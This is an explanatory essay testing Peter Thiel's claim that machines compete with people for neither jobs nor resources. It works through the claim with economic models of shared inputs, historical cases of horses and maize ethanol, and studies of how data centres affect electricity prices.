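# Would advanced machines compete with people for food, housing, care and other resources?

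## What is the argument that robots would not compete with people for resources?

People live on scarce things. Food takes land and water, a house takes land and materials and builders' time, and looking after a sick or elderly person takes hours of somebody's day. When more buyers want the same things, either producers make more of them or the price rises and some people go without. That is all that competition for resources means in economics, and it needs no ill will on anyone's part. Economists, technologists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced machines would add to it. (The word "machines" here covers AI systems, the computers they run on, and robots.)

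The simple argument is that robots, whatever their effect on the job market, do not need food or housing and will never need nursing in old age. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made this case most plainly in two pieces published in September 2014. One is the chapter "Man and Machine" in *Zero to One*, a book about start-ups that he wrote with Blake Masters, and the other is the *Financial Times* essay "Robots are our saviours, not the enemy".

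### Workers who compete twice

Thiel's argument starts with globalisation. Ross Perot, who ran for US president in 1992, warned that free trade would send American jobs to Mexico with a "giant sucking sound". Two decades later, Thiel thought, Americans feared losing jobs to server farms in Texas in the same way. He considered the analogy false because "people compete for jobs and for resources; computers compete for neither."

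Workers in different countries can compete for the same jobs. A factory can replace an American worker with a cheaper one abroad, because one person can usually learn to do what another does. The standard defence of free trade is that each side specialises in what it does relatively well and both end up richer. Thiel accepts the theory but questions how well it worked out for many workers. He points out that the gains from trade are largest when the two sides differ greatly, and that globalisation mostly brought a very large number of people willing to do repetitive work for very low pay.

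The other, less familiar half of the argument is that those workers spend their pay on much the same things as everyone else. Americans got cheap toys and textiles from China, but in Thiel's account they also paid more for petrol once millions of Chinese motorists wanted it. Everybody needs food and shelter, and people want more once they have the basics. Families with enough calories start to want pork instead of grain, and oligarchs everywhere drink the same champagne. Foreign workers therefore affect both the wages an American household earns and the prices it pays.

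Thiel argued that computers do not compete with people for resources. "Computers do not eat", he wrote in his *Financial Times* essay, excerpted at length in Equitable Growth's *Need We Fear the Robot Uprising?* (2014). He said the alternative to working with computers is a world of falling wages and rising prices in which everyone "competes both to work and to spend".

Thiel made this argument while believing that resources were scarce. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel*, reported for *Fortune* that Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, bet from 2002 that oil production was near its peak. The bet paid off while oil rose from about $40 to $140, until prices collapsed in 2008. Early in the book, Thiel warns that if every Indian household lived as Americans do, with today's tools, the result would be an environmental catastrophe. In the newspaper essay, he calls "spiralling demand for resources"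 the great long-term threat from globalisation, in a sentence that Pragmatic Capitalism's *Why We Need Robots to Win the Technology War* quotes. He saw machines as a solution because they would add to what the world produces without adding more people to feed.

The economist J. Bradford DeLong stated the mechanism more exactly than Thiel had, in a reply that appeared as the World Economic Forum's *Will robots make our lives better or worse?* (2014). Foreign workers did the job more cheaply and then consumed the value they had created. Computers do the job and consume next to nothing, so the value is left over for people. One can write this as a subtraction. If a worker produces goods worth *Y* and uses up goods worth *C*, then *Y* − *C* remains for everyone else. For a foreign worker who spends the whole wage, *C* equals the wage. For Thiel's computer *C* is close to zero. (DeLong went on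 to doubt that ordinary workers would see much of the surplus in their pay.)

The subtraction is helpful, but it combines different kinds of things. If *Y* consists of fraud checks and *C* of electricity, for example, a machine can produce far more value than it uses and still make electricity more expensive for people who have no use for fraud checks.

### The three premises

Thiel's argument has three premises, though he does not number them. The evidence for each is of a different kind.

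The part of the argument that most people remember is that machines have no appetites. Computers, in Thiel's words, "don't yearn for more luxurious foods or beachfront villas in Cap Ferrat". For food and villas, this is hard to dispute, and it is as true of a humanoid robot as of a laptop.

**The argument also assumes that the resources machines do use are trivial.** The chapter says computers require only "a nominal amount of electricity". That can be true one year and false another, and it is unclear whether it refers to one machine or all of them. Elon Musk expects a billion robots in the United States within ten years, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn't Understand His Own Robot Revolution*. Thiel reportedly replied that if Musk really believed this, he could stop worrying about the federal deficit, because the deficit would take care of itself. Like the 2014 argument,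 this reply treats robots as pure gain. But suppose, for illustration, that each robot drew 100 watts on average, roughly what a human body takes in as food. A billion robots would then draw 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large nuclear reactors. That total is not nominal, even though each robot would use little.

The podcaster Joe Rogan put roughly this point to Thiel in 2024, remarking that companies were "literally building nuclear reactors to power AI". *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* transcribes Thiel's reply: "Well, they're talking about it." The correction was fair, but even talk of building reactors suggests that AI needs enough electricity to matter.

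**Machines and people are good at different things.** People form plans and make decisions in complicated situations, while computers process enormous amounts of data but struggle with judgements that any human finds easy. Thiel's main evidence came from PayPal, which in its early years was losing upwards of $10 million a month to credit card fraud. The company wrote software to catch the thieves, but they changed their tactics within an hour or two. Human analysts were harder to fool but could not read every transaction, so PayPal had the software flag suspicious payments and a person make the final decision. Palantir later took the same approach with software it sold to governments, whose analysts used it to find fraud and insider trading.

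Thiel's other example was a Google system that in 2012 scanned 10 million YouTube thumbnails and learned to recognise a cat with 75% accuracy. It needed 16,000 processors and still did worse than a four-year-old. Thiel concluded that computers are complements to people, meaning that each makes the other more productive, as a saw does for a carpenter, rather than substitutes that an employer could use instead.

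The PayPal story is good evidence that this arrangement worked at PayPal, but it is less clear how far it generalises. *Book Review*, an otherwise admiring essay on *Zero to One*, calls the claim about complements possibly "a bit tautological", since any sufficiently advanced tool ends up complementing somebody's work. The reviewer asks whether AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, empowers the chemists who design drugs or makes obsolete the biologists who used to work out those shapes in the laboratory. The reviewer grants that for now the answer may be neither. Still, the example shows that the same machine can complement one person and replace another, which Thiel's phrasing obscures.

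### Jobs and resources are separate questions

Thiel puts jobs and resources in a single sentence, and readers have tended to accept or reject them together. Neither claim implies the other.

Competing with people for jobs is different from competing with them for resources. A solar-powered pocket calculator does arithmetic that offices once paid clerks to do, but it uses hardly any resources, since it can run on the light of a desk lamp. An aluminium smelter put nobody out of work, because nobody could ever do electrolysis by hand, yet its owner buys as much electricity as a good-sized town. Similarly, a retired couple who move to the coast take no one's job but still bid for a house.

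The premise about different abilities therefore supports only the claim about jobs. Even if that premise were false and machines could do everything people do, they might still use so little that food and housing cost no more than before. Proof that AI makes every worker more productive would also not show how it affects electricity bills. Refuting the resource claim requires challenging the premises about appetites and trivial use, because evidence of lost jobs does not bear on either.

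The two claims are logically independent, but in practice one can affect how plausible the other is. The more kinds of work machines can do well, the more of them it is profitable to build and run, and the less likely their total use of any resource is to stay nominal. Thiel's claim about electricity gained some of its plausibility from his picture of computers as limited and specialised.

### A tool that wants nothing

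Thiel treats the machine as a tool that owns nothing and has no aims of its own. "We don't trade with computers any more than we trade with livestock or lamps", he writes. Computers need electricity, but he says they are "not even smart enough to want" it.

Thiel's chapter also discusses "strong AI", a hypothetical machine that would outdo people at everything, and does not rule it out. But according to Shortform's *Humans and Technology*, he thought it too far beyond the technology of the day to be worth worrying about in this century. CNNMoney's *Peter Thiel* reports that he told a conference in February 2015 that the idea of intelligent robots threatening middle-class jobs was "like science fiction" and said, "It might happen in 100 years, maybe never."

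Progress has been much faster than that. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, although people still directed the work and set the priorities.

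This mainly weakens the premise about abilities, at least in Thiel's version, which treats planning and judgement as human strengths. It does not show that machines have started to want food or anything else for themselves. The remark about not being smart enough to want electricity is harder to defend, because it attributes the absence of wants to a lack of intelligence, and that explanation gets weaker as the systems improve. A very capable machine may want nothing for itself for other reasons, but Thiel does not give any, and given his timetable he had little reason to.

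### What machines want and what they use

Judging the claim about resources requires a few terms from economics, all of which describe ordinary buying and selling.

*Final demand* is demand for a good because a person wants to consume it, as when someone buys a loaf of bread to eat. *Derived demand* is demand for an input because the buyer needs it to make something else. A baker's demand for flour is derived, and she would stop buying it if her customers gave up bread. Derived demand moves prices just as final demand does, since the baker's reason for buying flour doesn't change what the mill charges.

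Thiel's own example of the Chinese family that switches from grain to pork shows how this can matter. To meet the family's demand for pork, a farmer buys grain to feed a pig. The pig has no money and trades with nobody, and Thiel lists livestock alongside lamps as things that are no rival to anyone. Yet nobody else can eat the grain the pig eats, and a poorer family that still lives on grain may have to pay more for it. The same is true of maize used to make ethanol for a car, even though a car, unlike a pig, never gets hungry. In both cases the rivalry is between people, and one person's use of the animal or machine affects another person's food supply.

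Grain in this example is a *shared factor*, an input that both the machine and the production of human necessities use. Some inputs are not shared in any way that matters. Only printers use toner, so an office that triples its printing has no noticeable effect on food prices. Electricity is a shared factor because it runs servers as well as refrigerators, hospital wards and the pumps that water fields.

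How much a new buyer of a shared factor hurts existing buyers depends on how easily producers can make more of it. Supply is *elastic* when producers can increase output with little change in price. If a town suddenly wants twice as many T-shirts, for example, factories can print them at about the same price. Economists measure elasticity by dividing the percentage change in the quantity producers offer by the percentage change in price that causes it. To get 10% more output, the price must rise by about 2% if the elasticity is 5 and about 20% if it is 0.5, and existing buyers pay that increase too.

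At the far end are *fixed factors*, whose quantity nobody can increase, or only slowly, however high the price goes. The shoreline at Cap Ferrat is one. When more people want to live there, its owners receive more money, but the amount of shoreline stays the same. Economists call this extra income *rent*, a term they use for any income that the owner of an input receives because the input is scarce. When a flat beside a railway station earns its landlord more than an identical flat an hour's walk away, the difference is rent in this sense.

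Thiel's remarks about villas and luxurious foods show that computers have no final demand for what people consume. But his conclusion that "computers compete for neither" also requires their derived demand to be negligible, or to fall on inputs that people do not need or can easily get more of. His only support for this is the word "nominal", and he offers no figures. A machine may have no human needs and still run on something people cannot do without, because people need electricity too. In a chapter of the same book about failed solar companies, Thiel calls energy "the master resource" and explains that "it's how we feed ourselves, build shelter".

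## When do different wants prevent competition, and when do they not?

Suppose a person and a robot each have 10 units of food and 10 computer chips, and the robot can own and trade things. The person wants only food, and the robot wants only chips. If they swap, each ends up with 20 units of what it wants. Neither has given up anything it had a use for, and neither could gain by taking more from the other, so in this case their different wants do prevent competition.

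If the robot also wanted only food, the two would have to share the same 20 units, and every unit the robot got would be one the person went without. A robot that mostly wanted chips but liked a little food would compete with the person only over that small amount of food. So when the goods already exist, the amount of competition depends on how much the wants overlap.

But food and chips have to be produced, and two goods can need the same input even if their buyers see them as completely different. The exchange example leaves this out because it starts after production is over.

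### A hundred units of land

Suppose there are 100 units of land, and each unit can either grow one unit of food or hold one unit of computing equipment. People spend $60 on land for food, and the companies that operate machines spend $20 on land for computing. Together they spend $80 on 100 units, so the price settles at $0.80 per unit. People get 75 units and the companies get 25.

Now computing becomes more profitable and the operators spend 180. Total spending is 240, so the price rises to 2.40. The 60 that people spend buys only 25 units, so they have a third of the food they had before. This happens even though the machines still want no food and the people still want no computing.

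In general, if people spend *P*, the operators spend *M* and there are *L* units of land, the price per unit is (*P* + *M*)/*L* and people get *L* × *P*/(*P* + *M*) units. Their share of the land equals their share of the spending, whatever either side wants the land for.

The example assumes that people spend 60 whatever happens. In practice, hungry people would first cut back on other things to buy food. But to keep all 75 units, they would have to outspend the operators three to one, which means paying 540, nine times as much as before. Most households would do something in between, so they would have somewhat less food and somewhat less of everything else.

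The operators' demand for land comes from demand for computing, so their 180 ultimately comes from people who buy computing. Every household pays more for food as a result, but only those that buy computing get something in return.

### Four ways people can keep their food

People lose in this example because machines need the same land as crops, the amount of land is fixed, computing doesn't help farming, and somebody else collects the rent. Dropping any one of these assumptions can protect people, at least in this calculation.

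**Machines might use different land.** If servers can stand in a desert where nothing grows, the operators' 180 goes to whoever owns the desert. Only people bid for farmland, so its price falls to 0.60 and they get all 100 units, more than they had at the start. The economist Anton Korinek has stated this condition formally, in terms of the inputs that people and machines each need. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every important input, not only land. If the desert site draws on a river that irrigates crops, people and machines compete for water instead.

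**Supply might be elastic.** Suppose anyone can bring new land into use at 0.80 a unit. The operators then spend 180 to buy 225 units, people keep their 75 units, and the total grows from 100 to 300. Most real cases fall between this and a fixed supply. The table shows what happens to people at different supply elasticities when the operators' spending rises from 20 to 180.

| Elasticity of supply | Price of land | Units people get |
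|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 2.40 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 28 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 62 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 75 |

I would not read much into the exact values, but the pattern is useful.

Even at an elasticity of 1, people lose more than 40% of their land. But an input that is nearly fixed this season may be fairly elastic over a decade, since farmers can clear and drain more land in ten years than in one.

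**Machines might raise food yields.** If computing leads to better seeds and farming methods, and each unit of land grows three units of food instead of one, then 25 units of land feed as many people as 75 did. Land still costs 2.40, but a unit of food costs a third of that, the original 0.80. Yields have to rise by the same factor as total spending on land to make up for the lost land. If they only doubled, people would have a third less food than before. Tripling the output of something else, such as fraud checks, would still leave people with a third of the food they had.

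**People might own the land.** They could then keep 75 units for themselves and rent the other 25 to the operators for the whole 180. They wouldn't need the 540 it would take to outbid the operators. They would eat as well as before, and their income from the operators would rise from 20 to 180.

This last condition protects only the owners, and it can make things worse for everyone else. Suppose half the people own all the land, and each half used to eat from 37.5 units of it. The owners keep their 37.5 units. The operators spend 180 and the landless half spend 30 on the remaining 62.5, so the price is 3.36 per unit and the landless get about 9 units. They would have got 12.5 if the owners had also bought land with a fixed budget.

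The economist David Friedman uses the same point against the common reassurance that, after automation, people could always go back to making what they need the old-fashioned way. To do that, they would have to outbid the new users of land, raw materials and capital. He writes that a group could go back if it owned all of these, but not if it owned only its own labour. *Land and Labor in a World of Robots*, an essay on the website Progress.org, argues that competition would eventually erode robot makers' profits and leave the surplus with landowners. It proposes dividing the rent equally among everyone, which would in effect make everyone an owner.

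### The parallel in ecology

Ecologists have a similar rule that species must differ in their needs in order to coexist. The biologist Georgy Gause popularised it, as *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Simon Levin later showed that, in a large class of models, the number of species that stably coexist cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. A limiting factor is whatever holds back a population's growth, such as light, nitrogen or predators.

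David Tilman's version is closer to the land example. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* summarises it as two rules. Each species must be limited by a different resource, because if two share one, the species that can get by on less of it will drive out the other. Each species must also consume more of the resource that limits it most.

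Species can therefore share a resource without competing for it, as long as there is plenty. Two animals in a forest breathe the same air without running short. Likewise, machine operators will bid 180 for land only if land is what limits them. If they run out of chips first, the extra money goes to chip makers and farmland stays cheap. It can be hard to tell in advance which input will run short. Levin thought that identifying limiting factors in nature was likely to be "extremely difficult".

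The parallel is limited because plants don't trade or collect rent. Coexistence also requires only that neither species die out, and people who are down to 25 units of land may still meet that condition.

### Tractors and the land that fed horses

Long before computers, David Ricardo worried that horses could compete with people for food. In a passage that Friedman quotes, he imagined a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a bigger harvest by giving the food of fifty of them to horses. The farmer would profit from the switch, but Ricardo thought it would hurt the men unless the farmer's income rose enough to employ them as well as keep the horses. He added that improvements usually arrive gradually, which makes such a sudden switch less likely.

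Horses did use a lot of land. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the American tractor (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on farms consumed the output of roughly 22% of harvested US cropland, and animals in cities and mines consumed another 5%. The cropland used to feed these animals peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, then fell to 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960 as engines replaced the animals. Farm horses and mules also grazed roughly 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, most of which later went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

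The area of harvested cropland had stopped growing by about 1920, but farmers could keep producing more for people because they no longer had to feed so many horses. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that this "almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices". They infer this from the acreage rather than measuring it, though it would be surprising if 88 million acres made no difference. Cheaper crops helped people who bought food but hurt farmers, and Olmstead and Rhode think the lower prices added to the pressure for government farm programmes between the wars.

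The tractor met the first condition because it ran on petroleum, which did not take up fields. It also raised yields somewhat, since farmers could plough and harvest at the right time. Olmstead and Rhode point out that the cost of fuel has to be subtracted from the gain from the released land. In 1955 farmers spent $1.1 billion on fuel and lubrication for tractors. But their total spending on tractors, including purchases and repairs, was only about 6% of farm production and living expenses.

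Tractors eased competition for land, but they also competed with farm workers for jobs. By Olmstead and Rhode's lower estimate, tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm labour a year by 1960, equivalent to about 1.7 million workers.

This benefit for land depended on cheap oil. *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies* (Carter, Rausser and Smith, 2017) reports that the US Geological Survey estimated in 1920 that petroleum production would peak within a few years. Many people expected alcohol from grain and potatoes to become the main motor fuel. But new oil discoveries in the American Southwest kept petrol cheap. Without them, farmers might have used the land freed from growing horse feed to grow fuel for tractors.

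### Cars that run on maize

Something like this did happen with cars about eighty years later. The US Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress passed in 2005 and expanded in 2007, requires a minimum amount of biofuel in motor fuel each year. Most of that biofuel has been ethanol from maize. Carter and colleagues report that ethanol's share of the US maize crop rose from 14% in 2005 to 36% in 2014, although about a third of each bushel used for ethanol returns to the food system as animal feed.

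American farmers plant maize on over 90 million acres, and more than a third of that land is used for ethanol, according to a 2022 commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. That is at least 30 million acres, or about 20 million after subtracting the share that comes back as animal feed. Growing fuel for cars therefore takes up roughly a quarter to a third as much cropland as the decline of working horses freed.

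Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated that the mandate raised the price of four staples (maize, wheat, rice and soybeans) by 20% (95% confidence interval: 14% to 35%). This figure assumes that a third of the crop is recovered as feed.

It is hard to separate the behaviour of farmers from that of buyers. High prices may lead farmers to plant more, but may also result from farmers having planted less. To get around this, Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in a working-paper version of the same study, added up the four crops' harvests in calories and looked at years when yields departed from their usual trend, mostly because of the weather.

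A bad summer cuts the harvest without changing how much people want to eat, so the resulting price rise shows how buyers respond to scarcity. The poor harvest also runs down grain stores, which raises the price farmers expect for the next crop. Their output the following year shows how supply responds.

Neither side turned out to respond much. The elasticity of supply was between 0.08 and 0.13, so a 10% higher price brought only about 1% more production. The elasticity of demand was between −0.05 and −0.08, so the same price rise cut consumption by less than 1%. Ethanol required about 5% of the world's calories from these crops, and the price had to rise until extra production and lower consumption together made up for it:

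price rise = 0.05 / (supply elasticity − demand elasticity)

With mid-range values of 0.10 and −0.06, this gives 0.05/0.16, or about 31%. Roberts and Schlenker's average was about 30% before counting the returned feed and 20% after. They calculated that with a 30% price rise, farmers would produce about 3.5% more calories and consumption would fall by about 1.5%. Most of the extra production came from planting more land rather than from higher yields.

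A fall of 1.5% is much milder than the loss of two-thirds in the land example. Ethanol took a small share of the world's crops, and people mostly kept buying food and paid more for it. But a worldwide average can hide hardship, since a family that spends much of its income on grain has little else to cut. The working paper put the loss to food consumers at $155 billion a year before the feed adjustment. Producers gained most of that amount, so the policy moved money from food-importing countries, which include most developing countries, to food-exporting ones. Much as in the land example, ownership protected landowners and farmers with crops to sell, but not people who only bought food.

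Roberts and Schlenker blamed ethanol for only part of the food crisis of 2006 to 2008, when the price of maize nearly quadrupled. They thought growing demand in Asia, drought in Australia, low stocks and export bans probably mattered too.

### Disputes about the estimate

Later researchers have questioned both the size of the effect and how much of it the mandate caused. In a preliminary paper, *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012) allowed for unobserved influences that persist from one year to the next. They estimated elasticities of 0.11 for supply and −0.05 for demand, and again found a price rise of 30% before counting the feed.

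Carter and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that a lasting mandate should raise prices more than a temporary bad harvest does. Traders can soften a bad harvest by selling stored grain, but storage cannot long supply a mandate that takes more maize every year. They separated lasting changes from temporary ones by looking at grain stocks and at the gap between current prices and prices for future delivery. They estimated that the 2007 expansion alone raised the long-run price of maize by 31%. It required about 1.3 billion more bushels a year, after subtracting the by-products used as animal feed.

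The 90% confidence interval runs from 5% to 95%, so the effect could be modest or very large. The estimate also covers only maize, so it isn't directly comparable with Roberts and Schlenker's figure for four staples. Carter and colleagues mention a much lower estimate by Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck, who found that ethanol raised maize prices by less than 10% in 2007.

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, also found a 31% increase for maize, along with increases of 19% for soybeans and 20% for wheat, though the interval for soybeans includes zero. Smith worked on both studies, and both start from the same 1.3 billion bushels, so their agreement on maize is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be. Lark and colleagues estimated that farmers planted an extra 2.8 million hectares of maize a year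 on existing cropland by growing it more often, and that total cropland was 2.1 million hectares larger than it would otherwise have been.

Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*, objected that ethanol production would have grown for other reasons, including tax credits, changes in the oil price and a ban on MTBE, a rival fuel additive that had contaminated drinking water. They also criticised Lark and colleagues for combining separate calculations instead of using one model in which crop prices and land use adjust at the same time. Using aerial images of two counties, they argued that much of the supposedly new cropland was fallow land that farmers bring back into use when maize prices rise.

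The objection about other causes seems fair as a criticism of claims about what the law did. It matters less to whether cars and people compete for land, because an acre of maize grown for fuel uses the same land whether a mandate or high oil prices led the farmer to plant it. Lark and colleagues say their results describe the expansion of maize ethanol, whatever caused it. They estimate that each additional billion gallons of annual ethanol demand raises maize prices by 5.6%.

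## Do data centres raise what people pay for electricity, water and electronics?

Cars compete with people for maize because both draw on the same fields. Similarly, data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and most other online services, draw on the same power grid as people's homes. Thiel called the electricity that computers need "nominal", and there are now good figures to check that claim.

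The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household bills. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and projects 950 for 2030. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' use grew 17% in 2025, while total electricity use grew 3%. The trade publication Enlit World, citing the same study, reports that data centres focused on AI used 50% more electricity than the year before. Their use rose even though the power needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

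Spread over a year, 950 terawatt-hours is about 108 gigawatts, roughly what a billion robots would draw in the earlier illustration and slightly more than Japan uses today. But the IEA expects data centres to account for only about 3% of world electricity demand, up from 1.5% in 2025.

A use that takes a small share of supply can still raise prices. Roberts and Schlenker found that ethanol raised the price of four staple crops by a fifth, though it needed only about 5% of their calories. Electricity is much harder to transport than maize, so data centres' share of demand on each grid matters more than their share worldwide. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, cite a figure of about 4.5% for data centres' share of US electricity in 2024 and projections of 9% to 17% for 2030. In Virginia the share is already above 20%.

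### How a data centre reaches a household bill

Most American households pay a rate per kilowatt-hour that covers the cost of generating power, keeping enough power plants available for when supply is tightest, and the lines that deliver the power. A new data centre can change all of these costs, and regulators decide how customers split some of them.

Much of the country buys its power in wholesale markets. The grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for everyone. Suppose existing customers buy 100 units at $30 each. A data centre then buys 10 more, so the operator has to call on a more expensive plant, and the price rises to $33. The data centre pays $330 for its power. The existing customers together pay $300 more for the same amount of power as before. That $300 goes to the owners of the cheaper plants, whose costs have not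 changed, so it is rent in the sense used earlier.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect for Texas. They placed 371 data-centre projects at their reported locations in a computer model of the state's grid. The projects would have a total capacity of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, of which about 8 gigawatts was already operating. They then used the model to find the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines to supply the projects. Existing demand in Texas ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts, and the data centres would add 33 to 38 gigawatts at every hour of the day.

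With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price in the model rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, which adds 1.12 cents to each kilowatt-hour a household buys. New transmission lines add another 0.52 cents, for a total of 1.64 cents. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more.

More than two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from higher wholesale prices. A data centre can make its neighbours' electricity more expensive even if it pays its full share of the cost of new lines.

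The effect doesn't shrink in proportion if developers build fewer of the projects. The wholesale part is 0.67 cents with a quarter of the load, 0.71 with half, 0.76 with three-quarters and 1.12 with the full load. This seems to be because wholesale prices have to rise far enough to pay for new plants, whether the grid needs a few of them or many.

The figures depend heavily on the assumed weather and pricing rules. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather. When Zhou and colleagues added the Texas rule that raises prices as reserves run low, the wholesale part alone was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather and between 2.34 and 2.89 cents with weather from the other four years. The model covers only May to October, and Zhou and colleagues present the results as modelled effects, not as forecasts of actual bills.

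### Paying for power plants to be available

Texas has no separate market for keeping power plants available, but PJM does. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, according to Power Magazine. It holds auctions in which plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year, and it pays every winner the same daily price per megawatt. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

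These are the results in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year starts on 1 June.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Auction total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market, calculates what each auction would have cost without data centres. In its annual report, the company found that existing and forecast data centres raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by $6.5 billion, or 65.5% (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). News reports usually give this as 40% of the final total. The company's president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the latest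 auction's cost, or 38% of the total. Over the last four auctions, he put their share at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion. If suppliers passed on all $29.4 billion, it would come to about $110 a year for every person PJM serves, including what people pay indirectly through businesses.

The true amount is probably lower because, as PJM notes, many suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they don't pay the auction price on all their capacity. The monitor's comparison also appears to assume that the supply of power plants would have been the same without data centres. Lower prices might have led some plants to close, which would have pushed prices back up.

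Data centres explain only part of the increase. Without their $29.4 billion, the four auctions would still have cost about $34 billion, nearly four times what they would have cost at the 2024/25 level. Another cause is probably a change in how PJM credits power plants for reliability, which took effect with the 2025/26 auction.

Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction related to data centres not yet built at the time. PJM buys capacity in advance based on forecast demand, so its customers pay for that capacity even if the demand doesn't appear.

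### Who pays for the lines

The strain that new demand puts on the grid depends heavily on its location. Zhou and colleagues added the same 5 gigawatts of demand at six places in Texas without building anything new. At Houston, 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand went unserved over the season. At Childress, a small town in the north-west of the state, the shortfall was more than 500 times as large because the existing lines could not bring in enough power. Shortages of grid capacity can also delay new homes.

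In the model, building new transmission lines reduced the cost of serving all 371 projects when new gas plants could go only at existing plant sites. The cost was $16.7 billion a year with extra generation and batteries alone, and $4.5 billion a year with new lines as well.

Regulators usually recover the cost of power lines through a charge on all customers. In Texas, the charge depends on how much electricity each customer uses at the four moments in summer when demand on the grid peaks. Zhou and colleagues assumed that data centres would pay about $0.8 billion of the $2.7 billion annual cost of reinforcing the grid. If the formula left data centres out, the cost of the lines and the power would not change, but households would pay 1.87 cents more per kilowatt-hour instead of 1.64 cents more.

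Utilities also build capacity for expected demand that may not appear. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that if a data centre uses less power than its developer promised, regulators may let the utility recover the shortfall from everyone else. They give the example of AEP Ohio, which told residential customers to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres.

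### Evidence that data centres lowered bills

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. The grid has large fixed costs, and the more power it delivers, the less of those costs each kilowatt-hour has to cover.

Suppose a utility sells 100 units of electricity at an average cost of 15 cents, and a data centre buys another 20. If the extra units cost only 10 cents each to supply, because the lines and substations have spare capacity, the average falls to about 14.2 cents. If they cost 20 cents each, perhaps because the utility has to build everything new, the average rises to about 15.8 cents. Electricity customers can therefore end up paying less than before, whereas in the land example even unlimited supply could at best leave people where they started.

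Watten and colleagues argue that this happened in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Comparing states directly would be misleading, because developers prefer to build where they expect cheap power. The researchers instead used a 1947 plan for the interstate highway network. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow the highways. The planners knew nothing about today's electricity prices, so the length of planned highway in a state should affect those prices only through data centres, once one adjusts for population and economic output.

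By one estimate, 10% more data-centre capacity lowers average residential electricity rates by about 0.4%. If so, the growth in data centres from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6%.

The statistical tests clearly reject an increase, but I trust the direction of the effect less than they do. The length of a highway plan from 1947 never changes, so the method compares one state with another and cannot compare the same state before and after. If states with a lot of highway have cheaper power for some other reason, the estimate credits data centres with the difference. The effect was half as large when Watten and colleagues used only the data from 2019 onwards, and it was zero when they looked at changes from year to year. They think the savings take time to appear, which is possible. (Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electricity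 companies.)

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a peer-reviewed article from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about growth in electricity demand generally. Between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where it shrank. The American Public Power Association says the link with demand growth was among the most stable results in the laboratory's statistical analysis. But low prices may have caused the growth in demand by attracting new users, as Watten and colleagues themselves point out.

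Comparing states does at least show that data centres were not the main reason electricity bills rose in those years. California added few data centres for its size, yet its average prices rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, mostly because of wildfire costs. Virginia added the most data centres, and its rates rose about as much as the national average.

### Why the estimates point in different directions

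The two findings can both be right because they cover different periods. The studies that find savings use data up to 2024, while PJM's first expensive auction was for the year that began in June 2025. None of the monitor's $29.4 billion had reached customers' bills in the period that Watten and colleagues studied.

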